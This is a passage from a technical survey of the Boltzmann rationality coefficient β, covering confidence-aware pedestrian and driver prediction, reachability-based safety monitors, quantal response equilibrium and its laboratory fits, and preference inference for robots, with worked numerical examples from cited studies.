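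Two seconds is a lot at that speed, but Nakamura and Bansal chose these scenes because the predictor was likely to fail in them. They also adjusted the lowest value of β by hand until the car was safe in both scenes without being too cautious. The result shows what the method can do when well tuned, but not how often the car would brake unnecessarily in the other 998 scenes or whether the same setting would work in a third kind of emergency.

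The car's confidence in the predictor also recovered later when the lowest β was closer to 1, because the high-confidence and low-confidence forecasts are then more alike and each observation does less to distinguish them.

The tube is also narrower than it looks in one respect, because it excludes most of the network's original distribution for each control. The normal setting keeps only the central 7.5% of the probability. At the lowest β, 0.03, the standard deviation grows by a factor of 5.8, and the range covers about 41% of the original distribution. The tube is still large because it allows the driver to hold the most extreme values in the range for the full three seconds, which would be very unlikely in a forecast built from independent random choices.

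*Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* applies the idea to cars on German motorways. A network predicts each car's acceleration, and β multiplies the standard deviation of that prediction, so a high β here means low confidence. In tests on recorded driving, adding β, with five possible values from 1/3 to 3, improved the accuracy of forecasts two seconds ahead from 45% to 53% for cars staying in their lane and from 30% to 39% for cars changing lanes.

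In the examples shown, the belief settled on β = 1/3, the most confident value available. The network's predictions were evidently better than its uncertainty estimates implied, and the improvement came from the update narrowing the forecast, not from detecting that the predictor had failed. A fixed β of 1/3 might have done nearly as well, but the comparison did not include one. In one lane change, though, the belief took about four seconds to settle, so adapting β probably helped somewhat.

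A narrower forecast can still help prevent accidents. In a simulated crash in which a car cuts in, the estimated collision probability 2.6 seconds before impact was about 20% with the five values and 10% with β fixed at 1. In a similar event that ended without a crash, the highest estimate fell from 16% to 3%, which would avoid a false alarm. The highway study combines the probabilities at different moments as if they were independent, which Bajcsy considers too pessimistic. The exaggeration is modest with only five moments, 0.4 seconds apart. For example, a 1% probability at each of the five moments gives a combined probability of 4.9%.

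### How far a random walker gets

Someone who picks a new direction at random at every step, as the rule assumes at β = 0, doesn't get far. Suppose each step is one metre long and all directions are equally likely. The square of the distance from the start after n steps is the sum of the n squared step lengths, which is n, plus a product for every pair of steps. A product is positive if the two steps point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. Because the directions are independent, the products average zero. This leaves

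average of (distance²) = n

so the typical distance is √n. After 16 steps, the random walker is typically four metres from the start. Someone walking steadily in one direction is 16 metres away. At β = 0.05, the lower of the two fixed values in the 2018 trials, there is also a slight drift towards the goal, but over 16 one-metre steps it comes to only about 40 centimetres.

A low-confidence forecast is therefore wider than a high-confidence one, but narrower than the range of places a person could walk to. This probably explains the odd result with the coffee spill. A robot with β fixed at 0.05 predicts that the person will stay near their present position. It may plan to pass a few metres in front of them, and then has to swerve when they get there at normal walking speed.

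The gap depends on how finely the software divides time. In 16 seconds at one metre per second, a random walker taking one-metre steps typically gets four metres away. If the software uses ten-centimetre steps, the walker takes 160 of them and typically gets only 1.3 metres away, even though the person and the room are the same. Lu and colleagues count finer time steps among the benefits of their faster method. Finer steps make the forecast more detailed, but when β is low they also make it more optimistic unless the designer adjusts the model.

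The collision threshold adds a second problem, because the probability in any one place falls as the forecast spreads out. For the random walker with one-metre steps, the most likely half-metre square is the one around the starting point, and from about the eighth step on, even that square contains less than 1%. In a large open space, a robot with a 1% threshold would treat every position as safe at those steps. In a small room, the same robot may reject every position. If the forecast keeps the person inside a room 3.66 metres square, the size of the quadcopter's flying area, an even spread puts 1.9% in every half-metre square.

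Bajcsy describes the open-space case using the reachable set, which contains every position the person could occupy at a given time. For someone with a fixed walking speed, this set is a circle whose radius grows in proportion to time. With a threshold of zero, the forecast covers the entire circle at any finite β, because the Boltzmann rule gives every action a nonzero probability. With any threshold above zero, the share of the circle that the robot avoids shrinks towards zero as the forecast extends further ahead.

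This matters less if the robot replans often. After one step, a random walker and a purposeful one are equally far from where they started, but after four steps the random walker is two metres away and the purposeful one is four. Bajcsy suggests checking how much of the reachable set the low-confidence forecast covers at the time of the next replanning, and lowering the threshold until it covers enough. This is reasonable for a robot that can stop or dodge quickly, but a heavy or slow one needs a forecast that is right further ahead.

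A robot that ignores everything below 1% would still ignore the person even if the simulated walkers were more persistent. If each particle with a low β chose one random heading and kept it, the particles would form a ring 16 metres from the start after 16 steps. That ring would be about 100 metres round, so any half-metre of it would contain only 0.5% of the particles. To guard against purposeful movement in an unknown direction, the robot needs a different way to decide what to ignore.

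### Guarding against every likely action

*A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) applies the threshold to actions instead of places. The robot uses its model of the person only to rule out very unlikely actions, then prepares for every sequence of the remaining ones. This includes sequences that are improbable as a whole, provided that each action is likely enough when the person takes it.

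In the main example, a person may be walking to either of two goals. For each goal, the model gives the person's heading a normal distribution centred on the direction of the goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. The forecast proceeds like this:

1. Average the two distributions using the current belief about the goal, and discard headings whose probability density is below a threshold δ.
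2. For each remaining heading, move the person one step and update the belief as if the robot had seen that step.
3. Repeat from every resulting combination of position and belief.

The software does this in continuous time by solving an equation from control theory, but the logic is the same. The second step is necessary because a person's choices are connected. If the belief stayed fixed, the forecast would include people who switch between the two goals at every step.

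The threshold δ can be quite permissive. If the goals are equally likely and lie 45 degrees to either side of straight ahead, a δ of 0.02 per radian excludes only headings within roughly 35 degrees of directly backwards. Someone who walks straight ahead for 16 steps is inside the forecast at every step, because the forecast expands in proportion to time in every direction that δ does not exclude.

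*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which a person walks to a third goal, halfway between the two that the robot knows. A standard Bayesian forecast put most of its probability on the two known goals, and the robot using it collided with the person. A robot that avoided the person's entire reachable set had to leave the test area. The robot using the paper's forecast changed course early and passed safely.

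If every heading with a density of at least δ under the person's true goal also has a density of at least δ under the robot's current belief, the forecast is guaranteed to contain any walk made up of such headings. This guarantee holds even when the robot's probabilities are badly wrong, as long as they separate likely headings from unlikely ones.

Further simulations in Bajcsy's thesis showed that this protection makes the forecast larger. When the simulated person walked to a known goal with varying amounts of noise, the new forecast covered about 45% of the reachable set, roughly twice as much as the Bayesian forecast. In two other sets of simulations, the person either walked to one of seven goals or went around one of seven obstacles, all unknown to the robot. A forecast counted as accurate at a given moment only if it contained the person's whole path from then until the end of the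 forecast period. The Bayesian forecast became less accurate as the walks departed further from the model, while the new forecast remained more accurate.

The Bayesian forecast in these tests used a fixed standard deviation of 45 degrees. It had no β to lower when the person did something unexpected, so the simulations don't compare the robust method with confidence-aware prediction. An adaptive forecast would presumably have widened after the first surprising steps and done better, though the square-root limit would still have applied.

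The robust method also has practical drawbacks. It tracks a belief for every position, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible goals. Two goals are manageable, but the 21 destinations in the trials by Lu and colleagues would be far too many. The method produces a set of positions but does not indicate which are more likely, so the robot cannot choose the less risky of two routes that both cross the set. Like any method with a threshold, it also fails if the person does something the model has ruled out, such as turning back for a coat.

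Adding model confidence could fix this last problem. Suppose the list of possibilities includes a person who chooses every heading with equal probability, which corresponds to β = 0. Each heading then has a density of 1/(2π), or about 0.16 per radian. Once the robot's belief in this possibility exceeds about 13%, no heading's density falls below a δ of 0.02, and the forecast becomes the full reachable set. With a low β, the robot would then guard against everything the person could do.

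The drawback is the time the robot takes to become less cautious again. Bansal and colleagues calculated this for a robot that initially assigns a 90% probability to a person moving at random, when the person is walking straight. That probability takes 3.2 seconds to fall to 10% if the person keeps exactly to the line, and up to 11.2 seconds if they veer by about 15 degrees. Until then, the robot would have to avoid every place the person could reach, which in a small room may leave it with nowhere to go.

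## People who respond to the robot and to each other

The forecasts so far assume that the person would walk the same way if the robot weren't there. But pedestrians slow down, step aside or hurry through a gap in response to what is coming towards them, and drivers adjust in similar ways. The value of a person's action then depends on what someone else is about to do, so the robot can't fix the person's utilities in advance.

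Suppose a person and a robot reach a narrow doorway together. Going first is worth 5 to the person if the robot waits and −5 if it doesn't, while waiting is worth 3 either way. If the person thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot will wait, going first is worth 4 on average, and at β = 1 they go first 73% of the time. If they think the chance is 70%, going first is worth 2 on average, and they go first 27% of the time. The person has the same goal and β in both cases. But a robot whose model includes only the distance to the far side would treat waiting as noise and lower its estimate of β.

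The robot's best action depends on what the person does, and the person's choice depends on what they expect the robot to do. Game theory handles this loop by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies that remain consistent when each player takes the others' strategies into account.

### Noise that everyone expects

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) extended noisy choice to games in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player chooses noisily and has correct expectations about the others' noise. In the most common version, each player follows the Boltzmann rule, and the utility of an action is its average payoff given how often the other players actually take each of their actions.

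A version of matching pennies shows how this works. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let q be the probability that Row plays Up and p the probability that Column plays Left. Up earns Row 4p on average and Down earns 1 − p, so Up is better by 5p − 1. Left earns Column 1 − q and Right earns q, so Left is better by 1 − 2q.

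In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept for perfectly rational players, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Here that requires both differences to be zero, so Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left one fifth of the time. Oddly, Row's payoff of 4 doesn't affect how Row plays, because Row's probabilities only have to keep Column indifferent.

In a QRE, the two probabilities must satisfy both of these equations at once:

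q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (5p − 1)))

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (1 − 2q)))

At β = 1, Row plays Up about 72% of the time in equilibrium and Column plays Left about 39% of the time. One way to find this equilibrium is to let the players take turns responding to each other. If Row expects Column to choose at random, Row plays Up 82% of the time. Column responds by cutting Left to 35%, Row then cuts Up to about 67%, and the changes shrink until both players reach the equilibrium. At β = 2 the same procedure never converges, although an equilibrium exists. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, warns against this shortcut and uses software that traces the equilibrium upwards from β = 0.

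| β | Row plays Up | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 46% |
| 1 | 72% | 39% |
| 2 | 72% | 29% |
| 5 | 63% | 22% |
| 10 | 57% | 21% |
| No limit (Nash) | 50% | 20% |

Row's probability of playing Up rises and then falls as β increases. At low β, Column often plays Left by mistake, which makes Up attractive to Row. As β grows, Column makes fewer of these mistakes and Up loses its advantage. So if Row plays Up half the time, Row may be choosing at random or playing perfectly, and we can tell which only from Column's behaviour.

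In some games, the players' choices give no information about β. If Row's payoff of 4 were 1 instead, for example, both players would choose each option half the time at every β. Virk and colleagues' method for recovering rewards and temperature from competitive play therefore requires that players not choose uniformly at random.

### Fits to laboratory play

The economist Jack Ochs had people play this game for money in an experiment published in 1995, and McKelvey and Palfrey fitted a single β to both players' choices. Turocy reproduced their estimates:

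| Rounds | Observed Up, Left | Fitted Up, Left | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7%, 36.6% | 61.6%, 38.3% | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 57.3%, 39.3% | 61.0%, 40.5% | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0%, 30.2% | 61.4%, 30.1% | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 45.5%, 28.5% | 50.0%, 20.0% | Effectively infinite |

These values of β are for payoffs in 1982 US cents, and a point was worth four times as much to Column as to Row. In the units of the worked example, the first estimate is a β of 0.51 for Row and 2.06 for Column.

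In the first three blocks, QRE predicts Column's play far better than Nash equilibrium does. It does worse than Nash for Row in the first block, where it overshoots by nearly nine percentage points and Nash is off by less than three. In the third block, QRE fits both players' frequencies almost perfectly with only one adjustable number, which is fairly impressive.

The last block shows that estimates of β can mislead. Its estimated β is infinite, which would mean that the players had become perfectly rational, but both usually chose the worse option. Given how Column played, Up was the better choice for Row, who took it less than half the time. Left was the better choice for Column, who took it 28.5% of the time. A quicker method, which calculates each option's payoff from the observed frequencies and then fits β to the choices, gives a β of zero for the same four rounds, or completely random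 play. Neither estimate describes what these players did, because no QRE of this game has Row playing Up less than half the time.

Even when the model is right, estimates of β from short experiments are imprecise. Turocy simulated 100 experiments of 50 rounds each with a true β of 1.5. The standard method gave 1.5 on average, but individual estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2. The quicker method averaged 1.35, so it made the players look slightly noisier than they were.

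We can compare games by rescaling their payoffs to run from 0 to 1. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) reports that laboratory estimates of β on that scale lie between about 4 and 16. The first three estimates for Ochs's game become 2.1, 1.7 and 3.7, slightly below this range. McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates for two larger games, which Turocy also reports, become about 12 and 3. A β measured in one game may not apply in another, as with the on-screen learning tasks.

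### When a good fit means little

By the early 2000s, QRE had matched behaviour in auctions, bargaining and many other experiments. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) asked how much evidence this success gave for the theory. In its general form, QRE adds a random error to each action's payoff, as Thurstone's theory does. They proved that if the errors only have to average zero and be independent across actions, QRE can match any pattern of play in any finite game, as long as every action has some chance of being played. The same holds if the errors may depend on one another but must all have the same distribution.

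*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005), which replied to an earlier draft, gives a simple example of a model in which people choose the worse of two options 90% of the time. The worse option is worth 1 and the better one is worth 2. The model adds no error to the value of the better option. The error on the worse option is +2 with probability 90% and −18 with probability 10%, which averages zero. The worse option therefore looks worth 3 90% of the time, and people choose it whenever it does.

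A close fit in one game is therefore uninformative unless something restricts the errors, however many rounds people play. Haile and colleagues say this is not a criticism of QRE itself. The logit version, which uses the Boltzmann rule, restricts the errors and can rule out most outcomes in larger games. But researchers may not want some of its restrictions, such as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

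Goeree and colleagues' reply drops the errors and places four conditions directly on choices:

- Every action has some chance.
- Small changes in expected payoffs cause only small changes in behaviour.
- Raising an action's expected payoff, with the others fixed, makes it more likely.
- Actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones.

These conditions produce testable predictions without the exponential formula. In the worked game, Row must play Up at least half the time if Column plays Left more than a fifth of the time, and Column must play Left no more than half the time if Row favours Up. Together, these requirements restrict Up to between 50% and 100% and Left to between 20% and 50%, which is 15% of all possible pairs of frequencies. The first three blocks of Ochs's data fall inside this region. The last block falls outside, but it has only four rounds,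 so this may be chance.

The logit version can still fit anything within the region if each player has a separate β. The first block then fits exactly with β = 0.47 for Row and 9.1 for Column, an implausibly large gap. Requiring both players to share one β makes the test much stricter.

A better test is to change the payoffs and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. If Row's payoff of 4 rises to 9, Row still plays Up half the time in Nash equilibrium. QRE with β fixed at 1 predicts that Row will play Up 89% of the time, compared with 72% before. Goeree and colleagues proved that their four conditions always imply an increase in a family of games like this one, and several laboratory experiments found one. This is good evidence for noisy choice, but not for the Boltzmann rule in particular.

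Evidence that one distribution of errors works across different games is weaker. In the traveller's dilemma, two people name prices and the one who names the lower price earns a bonus. Haile and colleagues cite a study of this game in which a single distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs. But they also cite a formal test that rejected a fixed distribution, and a comparison across games in which a fixed distribution did poorly.

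### Wrong expectations and linked choices

QRE also assumes that people correctly anticipate how often others will make mistakes. That may be reasonable after 50 rounds of the same game, but someone meeting a delivery robot for the first time has little to base an expectation on.

Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed a looser alternative in *M Equilibrium* (2018). People must still choose better options more often, but their beliefs about others can be wrong as long as those beliefs rank the options as correct ones would. In the worked game, Row may believe that Column plays Left 90% of the time when the true figure is 30%, because Up is the better choice either way. The concept has no β to estimate. It predicts a whole region of outcomes, the same 15% as before in this game, and *S Equilibrium* (2023) objects that such regions can be unrealistically large even in simple games. A robot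 deciding whether to enter a doorway needs a more definite prediction.

Another approach is to model how far people think ahead. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) describes an experiment in which two players take turns choosing whether to end a game or let it continue. In the linear version of the game, a model that combines noisy choice with limited reasoning about the other player fitted significantly better than the form of QRE for games with several moves. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues use a similar idea for a person and a robot who control one machine. In their model, the simplest type of person ignores the robot, and more sophisticated types respond to a robot that has already adapted to a simpler type. In simulations without real people, the robot had lower costs when it planned for the estimated mix of types than when it planned only for the most likely one.

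QRE also assumes that players randomise independently, so at β = 1 in the worked game, the probability of Up and Left together is 0.72 × 0.39, or 28%. But two drivers at a junction watch each other, so one is more likely to go when the other slows down. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) allows for such links by predicting combinations of actions directly. Its model limits how much each player could gain by switching away from each action, then picks the most spread-out set of probabilities within those limits.

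On 12 two-by-two games played by people, the best fit of this model was much closer to the data than the best fit of QRE. This is limited evidence for the model, because it has four adjustable limits in such a game, while the frequencies of the four outcomes contain only three free numbers. Zhao and colleagues constructed games between people and language models in which the two sides' choices were independent, and QRE did better on those. It is not yet known whether the correlated model predicts new behaviour better than QRE.

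Researchers have also begun fitting β to language models. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) does this for repeated games but treats each round as a separate game, so it does not compare the results with human estimates. This caution seems right, since a player who sacrifices a round to influence later ones would appear irrational.

### Who leads and who gives way

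Traffic is the most developed application of these ideas in robotics. *EvoQRE* (2026) models drivers in traffic simulations with QRE, where each driver's Q-values depend on how all the other drivers behave. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied left turns made without a signal that holds back other traffic, and estimated drivers' rationality and driving styles from recorded trajectories.

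Tian and colleagues, whose safety monitor falls back on physical limits when β is low, avoid the circular reasoning of QRE by giving the two cars an order. One is the leader, who chooses a trajectory while anticipating how the other will react, and the other is the follower, who responds to it. The human driver may have either role. If the driver follows, the probability of a trajectory u is proportional to

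exp(β × R(u, robot's trajectory))

where R is the driver's total reward. If the driver leads, it is proportional to

exp(β × R(u, robot's best response to u))

The reward combines speed, comfort, staying in lane, progress and safety, with weights learned from recorded driving.

Suppose a robot car starts to merge in front of a driver, who can keep going or slow down to let it in. Keeping going is worth 5 to the driver if the robot backs off and 0 if it merges anyway, while slowing down is worth 3. A driver modelled as a follower takes the merge as given and compares 0 with 3, so at β = 1 they slow down 95% of the time. A driver modelled as a leader expects the robot to back off and compares 5 with 3, so at the same β they keep going 88% of the time.

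Tian and colleagues use three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20) in the joint belief over role and β, which gives six combinations. If all six start out equally likely and the driver keeps going, the probability that the driver is leading rises to 84%. If the driver then slows down in the same situation, neither role explains the two actions well, and β = 0.1 has a probability of 77%. By contrast, the controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) receives the roles as an input, so it cannot detect in this way that the driver sees the roles differently.

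### Dropping unlikely actions from the worst case

The monitor uses this belief to narrow a worst-case calculation. The standard calculation finds the backward reachable tube, which is the set of situations from which the other driver could force a collision within two seconds, whatever the robot does. When the cars reach the edge of this set, the monitor takes control from the robot's planner and steers away from danger. This keeps the robot safe if the calculation is right, but it guards against drivers who would swerve into the robot on purpose, so it often stops the robot from merging.

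Tian and colleagues shrink the tube as follows:

1. Generate a sample of trajectories the driver might follow.
2. Calculate the probability of each one, averaged over the current belief about role and β.
3. Discard those with a probability of 0.001 or less.
4. Find the most extreme steering and acceleration in any remaining trajectory.
5. Use the tube for a driver who may do anything between those extremes at any moment.

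The software looks up the tube in a precomputed bank. If the driver is clearly giving way, the tube excludes hard acceleration and shrinks. When β is low for both roles, all the trajectories become about equally likely, so none is excluded and the tube returns to nearly full size. But if the sample had more than 1,000 equally likely trajectories, each would fall below the threshold, so a designer who enlarges the sample has to lower the threshold as well.

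### Merging with simulated drivers

Tian and colleagues tested the monitor in simulations of merging into a roundabout and changing lanes on a highway, with 20 interactions for each type of driver. Some drivers followed the leader–follower model exactly, some followed it noisily, and some ignored it and held their controls constant, as a distracted driver might. The robot's planner always assumed that the driver would follow, so the monitor had to correct some of its mistakes. The table shows how often the monitor overrode the planner.

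| Driver | Roundabout, full tube | Roundabout, adaptive tube | Highway, full tube | Highway, adaptive tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it noisily | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores it | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

(The definition of this measure is a number of time steps, but Tian and colleagues describe the first drop as about 20%, so the figures may be percentages.)

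No collisions occurred with either tube. When drivers behaved as the model predicted, the adaptive tube intervened far less often than the full tube and raised the robot's reward in the roundabout by about 28%. When they didn't, it intervened almost as often as the full tube, as it should when its predictions fail.

Two further tests in the roundabout each removed one part of the method. Without β, the monitor still inferred the driver's role but treated the model as fully reliable. With drivers who didn't follow the model, it overrode the planner at a rate of only 11.3, and the collision rate was 25, which Tian and colleagues call a percentage. That would be five crashes if this test also had 20 interactions.

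The other test kept β but replaced the game with a model of a driver who pays no attention to the robot. This model couldn't explain the behaviour of simulated drivers who reacted to the robot, so β stayed low. There were no collisions, but the override rate was 24.7, about the same as with the full tube. β was low because the model left out drivers' reactions to the robot, as it would be for the person waiting at the doorway. Adding those reactions to the model let the robot be less cautious while staying safe.

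These comparisons strongly support using both parts, but they are weaker evidence of how safe the method is. Even with no collisions in 20 interactions, the true collision rate could be as high as about 14%. The drivers who followed the model were also designed to do so, while real drivers may switch roles halfway through a merge or misjudge what the robot intends.

### Replaying real traffic

Tian and colleagues tested the monitor on 200 interactions between pairs of cars from recorded traffic. They treated one car in each pair as the robot and replayed both recorded trajectories. They compared the full and adaptive tubes with the smallest tube their method could produce, which allows only the range of steering and acceleration that the other driver used in the next two seconds. No real monitor could compute that tube, because it depends on the driver's future actions.

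The adaptive tube was much closer in size to this minimum than the full tube was, and it flagged fewer interactions as unsafe. On average it remained larger than the minimum, which is reassuring, but it could still have been too small at some moments. Real drivers still entered situations that the adaptive tube marked as unsafe, and they drove less cautiously than even the smallest tube would require. One reason is that the calculation still assumes the other driver will choose the most dangerous of the allowed actions, while drivers generally count on each other to avoid a crash.

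The recorded drivers reacted to each other, but they couldn't react to the monitor, and each replay stopped when the cars entered the tube. The test therefore measures how often the monitor would have stepped in, but not what would have happened next. A robot that brakes suddenly during a merge changes what the driver behind it should do, and only a trial with real drivers could show how they respond.

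## Inferring goals and preferences when the coefficient is uncertain

To keep out of someone's way, a robot only needs to predict where they will go next. A robot that carries a person's coffee or plans their route also needs to know what they want, and it often has to infer this from what they do. It can start with a list of possible preferences and use Bayes' rule to favour those under which the person's choices were probable. The coefficient β sets how much each choice counts as evidence. The robot learns slowly if it assumes too low a value, and may mistake a slip for a preference if it assumes too high a value.

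### How much one choice counts

Suppose someone walks home either through a park or past some shops. The robot knows that they prefer one route by one unit of utility, but not which. Under the Boltzmann rule, each walk through the park multiplies the odds that they prefer the park by exp(β), which is about 1.1 at β = 0.1, 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 5. At β = 0 the odds don't change, because the model treats both routes as equally likely whatever the person prefers.

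If the person's true β is 1, they take the route they like less 27% of the time, and there is an 18% chance that they take it on most of their first three walks. If they take it on two of the three, a robot that correctly assumes β = 1 assigns 73% probability to the wrong preference, while a robot that assumes β = 5 assigns it 99.3%. Both robots infer the same preference, so the assumed β affects only their confidence here.

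With more options, β can also change which preference the robot judges more likely. Suppose the three routes home are again worth 4 (A), 5 (B) and 1 (C), and someone takes B nine times and C once, to post a letter. The robot doesn't know about the letter. It compares the true preference with a rival that differs only in valuing C at 4.5, perhaps for the view.

| Assumed β | Odds from nine trips along B | Odds from one trip along C | Odds from all ten trips |
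|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 to 1 for the truth | 1.3 to 1 against | 2 to 1 for |
| 1 | 24 to 1 for the truth | 23 to 1 against | about even |
| 5 | 2 to 1 for the truth | 37 million to 1 against | 18 million to 1 against |

At β = 5, both preferences make B very likely (99% and 92%), so a trip along B barely helps the robot tell them apart. The trip to the postbox is much stronger evidence, because someone who valued C at 1 would almost never go that way. After that trip, the robot would have to see more than 200 further trips along B before the odds were even again.

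### When no preference on the list fits

The robot's list may also leave out what the person cares about, and with a fixed β, the robot will still favour whichever entry fits best, even if the fit is poor. In their work on demonstrations and corrections, Bobu and colleagues avoided this by giving a robot arm a joint belief over β and the person's preferences.

The arm had to move a cup from a shelf to a table. A preference was a weight vector of fixed length over the three concerns: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. The researchers initially assigned equal probability to all 171 combinations of 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. To calculate how probable a demonstrated path was under each combination, they compared it with 1,500 computed paths, each optimised for a random weight vector.

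They first tried the method on three examples. The first was a computed path that kept the cup as close to the table as possible, and the robot inferred the right weights and the highest β. The second was a real person's attempt at the same task, and the robot inferred the right weights with a lower β. The third path was optimal for keeping the cup away from the person's body, a preference the model did not include. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all 19 sets of weights and was concentrated on the lowest values of β. The robot can therefore treat a low β for every preference on the list as a sign that the list is inadequate.

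Twelve people then guided the real arm. When they had to protect the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights with high confidence. In the example Bobu and colleagues highlight, the most likely β was 100. Pooling all 12 demonstrations made the robot's estimate of the weights more certain but lowered the most likely β to about 1, because two people had brought the cup too close to the laptop and a single β had to fit everyone. So a robot can infer what people want with high confidence while predicting that they will pursue it imperfectly. When people had to protect their own bodies instead, β was low for every set of weights, except in the demonstrations mentioned earlier that also happened to avoid the laptop. Pooling the demonstrations lowered β further.

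Bobu and colleagues describe several things a robot could do with a low β:

- **Ask.** If the most likely β is below a threshold for every preference, the robot stops and asks the person what they meant.
- **Ignore.** The robot discards the input and carries on with its task.
- **Discount.** The robot plans for the average cost under its updated belief. At β = 0 every preference gives the input the same probability, so the belief about preferences stays as it was. At higher values the input has more influence.

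The robot can also multiply each preference's cost by its β to prioritize the preferences it is most confident about. Asking the person seems best when they are there and the robot can wait, because only asking could reveal the missing concern. Ignoring the input is less disruptive, but the person may have to push the arm every time.

### Corrections while the robot is moving

Updating the full joint belief takes too long while the arm is moving, so Bobu and colleagues use a quicker method for physical corrections. It estimates β from how efficiently the person pushed:

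β = k / (2λ × (|u|² − |u\*|²))

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the modelled concerns by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose, for simplicity, that only the downward part of a push changes the distance to the table. Someone who pushes with a force of 5, of which 3 is downwards, uses 25 units of squared effort when 9 would have been enough. If 4.9 of the force is downwards, about 24 units would have been enough. The difference falls from 16 to about 1, so the estimate of β is about 16 times higher. A mostly sideways push suggests that the person was trying to change something other than the distance to the table.

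The robot then updates its weights:

new weights = old weights − α × w × (change in the modelled concerns)

α sets how fast the robot learns, and w is its probability that the model can explain the correction. At w = 1 this is the ordinary learning rule, and at w = 0 the weights stay the same. To learn how w should depend on β, the researchers recorded single pushes from another group of 12 people and labelled each one according to whether the model included the concern behind it. The method therefore needs labelled examples before the robot can use it.

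In the main user study, 12 people corrected the arm in four tasks. In two, it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's model included the relevant concern (height or angle) in one task of each pair. Each participant worked with both a robot that estimated β and one that kept it fixed. Participants saw the desired path beforehand, so the researchers knew what each correction was meant to achieve.

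When the model left out the relevant concern, the robot that estimated β got significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001), and its weights changed less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the model included the concern, neither measure differed significantly (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.16). Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is what we would expect if estimating β keeps the robot from learning the wrong preferences without teaching it the right ones.

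Bobu and colleagues note that a low β doesn't reveal whether a concern is missing or the Boltzmann rule itself has failed. They regard it as a bigger limitation that a wrong preference may explain the input well when the list of preferences is long. In the letter example, this happens with only two preferences. If the robot considers β = 0.1, 1 and 5 for both, with all six combinations equally likely at first, it ends up giving 96% to the rival preference with β = 5 and about 2% in total to the true preference. Treating β as uncertain does not prevent the error, because liking the view explains all ten trips too well. Only more varied observations would help, such as a day when the person has no letter and B is closed.

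### Guessing too high or too low

Many methods set β to 1. Ghosal and colleagues tested how much this matters on a ten-by-ten grid with tiles of four colours. The reward function gave each colour a value, and the learner had to infer these values from the feedback of simulated people, who demonstrated a path, chose the better of two paths, or picked the point at which the robot should stop.

Before the test, the learner fitted β using four known reward functions and five responses to each. It then received five responses based on an unknown reward function. The fitted values were off by about 0.05 on average, and the learner performed about as well as one that had the true β. A learner that assumed β = 1 did much worse when the true value was far lower. When the true value was higher, its plans were about as good as the others', but it estimated the colours' values less accurately.

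Part of the reason is mathematical. If a choice is d units worse than the best option, its probability under the true reward function is at most exp(−β × d), so raising the assumed β makes the true reward function look exponentially less likely. The best option always has a probability of at least one divided by the number of options, so choosing it can't be nearly as strong evidence against the true reward function.

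Ghosal and colleagues also argue that for someone who never makes a mistake, the true reward function is a maximum likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the choice rule, and the claim is not true in general. Suppose the true utilities of routes A, B and C are 4, 5 and 1, and a person always takes B. Utilities of 0, 5 and 0 make that record more probable than the true ones at any finite β above zero. The error does not matter if the robot only has to recommend a route, because B is best under both sets. It would matter if B closed and the robot had to choose between A and C, which the incorrect utilities rate equally.

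Further simulations modelled people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped when people undervalued later rewards (myopia) and when they focused on the most intense moment of an experience. It did not help when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes (optimism). When people had both of the first two biases, the learner that assumed β = 1 had an average regret of 0.37, on a scale where 0 matches the best plan and 1 matches random behaviour. Fitting β reduced this to 0.11, and a learner that knew the exact biases had 0.05.

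One reason for the difference is that the best-fitting β for a myopic person hardly varied between reward functions, so a value from the calibration tasks still worked in the test. For an optimistic person it varied a lot, and when the optimism was strong, the Boltzmann rule couldn't reproduce the behaviour closely under any reward function tested. Even a stable β and a close fit don't guarantee that the learner can identify the reward function. When people valued each step's reward at only a tenth of the previous step's, all the reward functions fit the behaviour about equally well, so the learner couldn't tell which was right.

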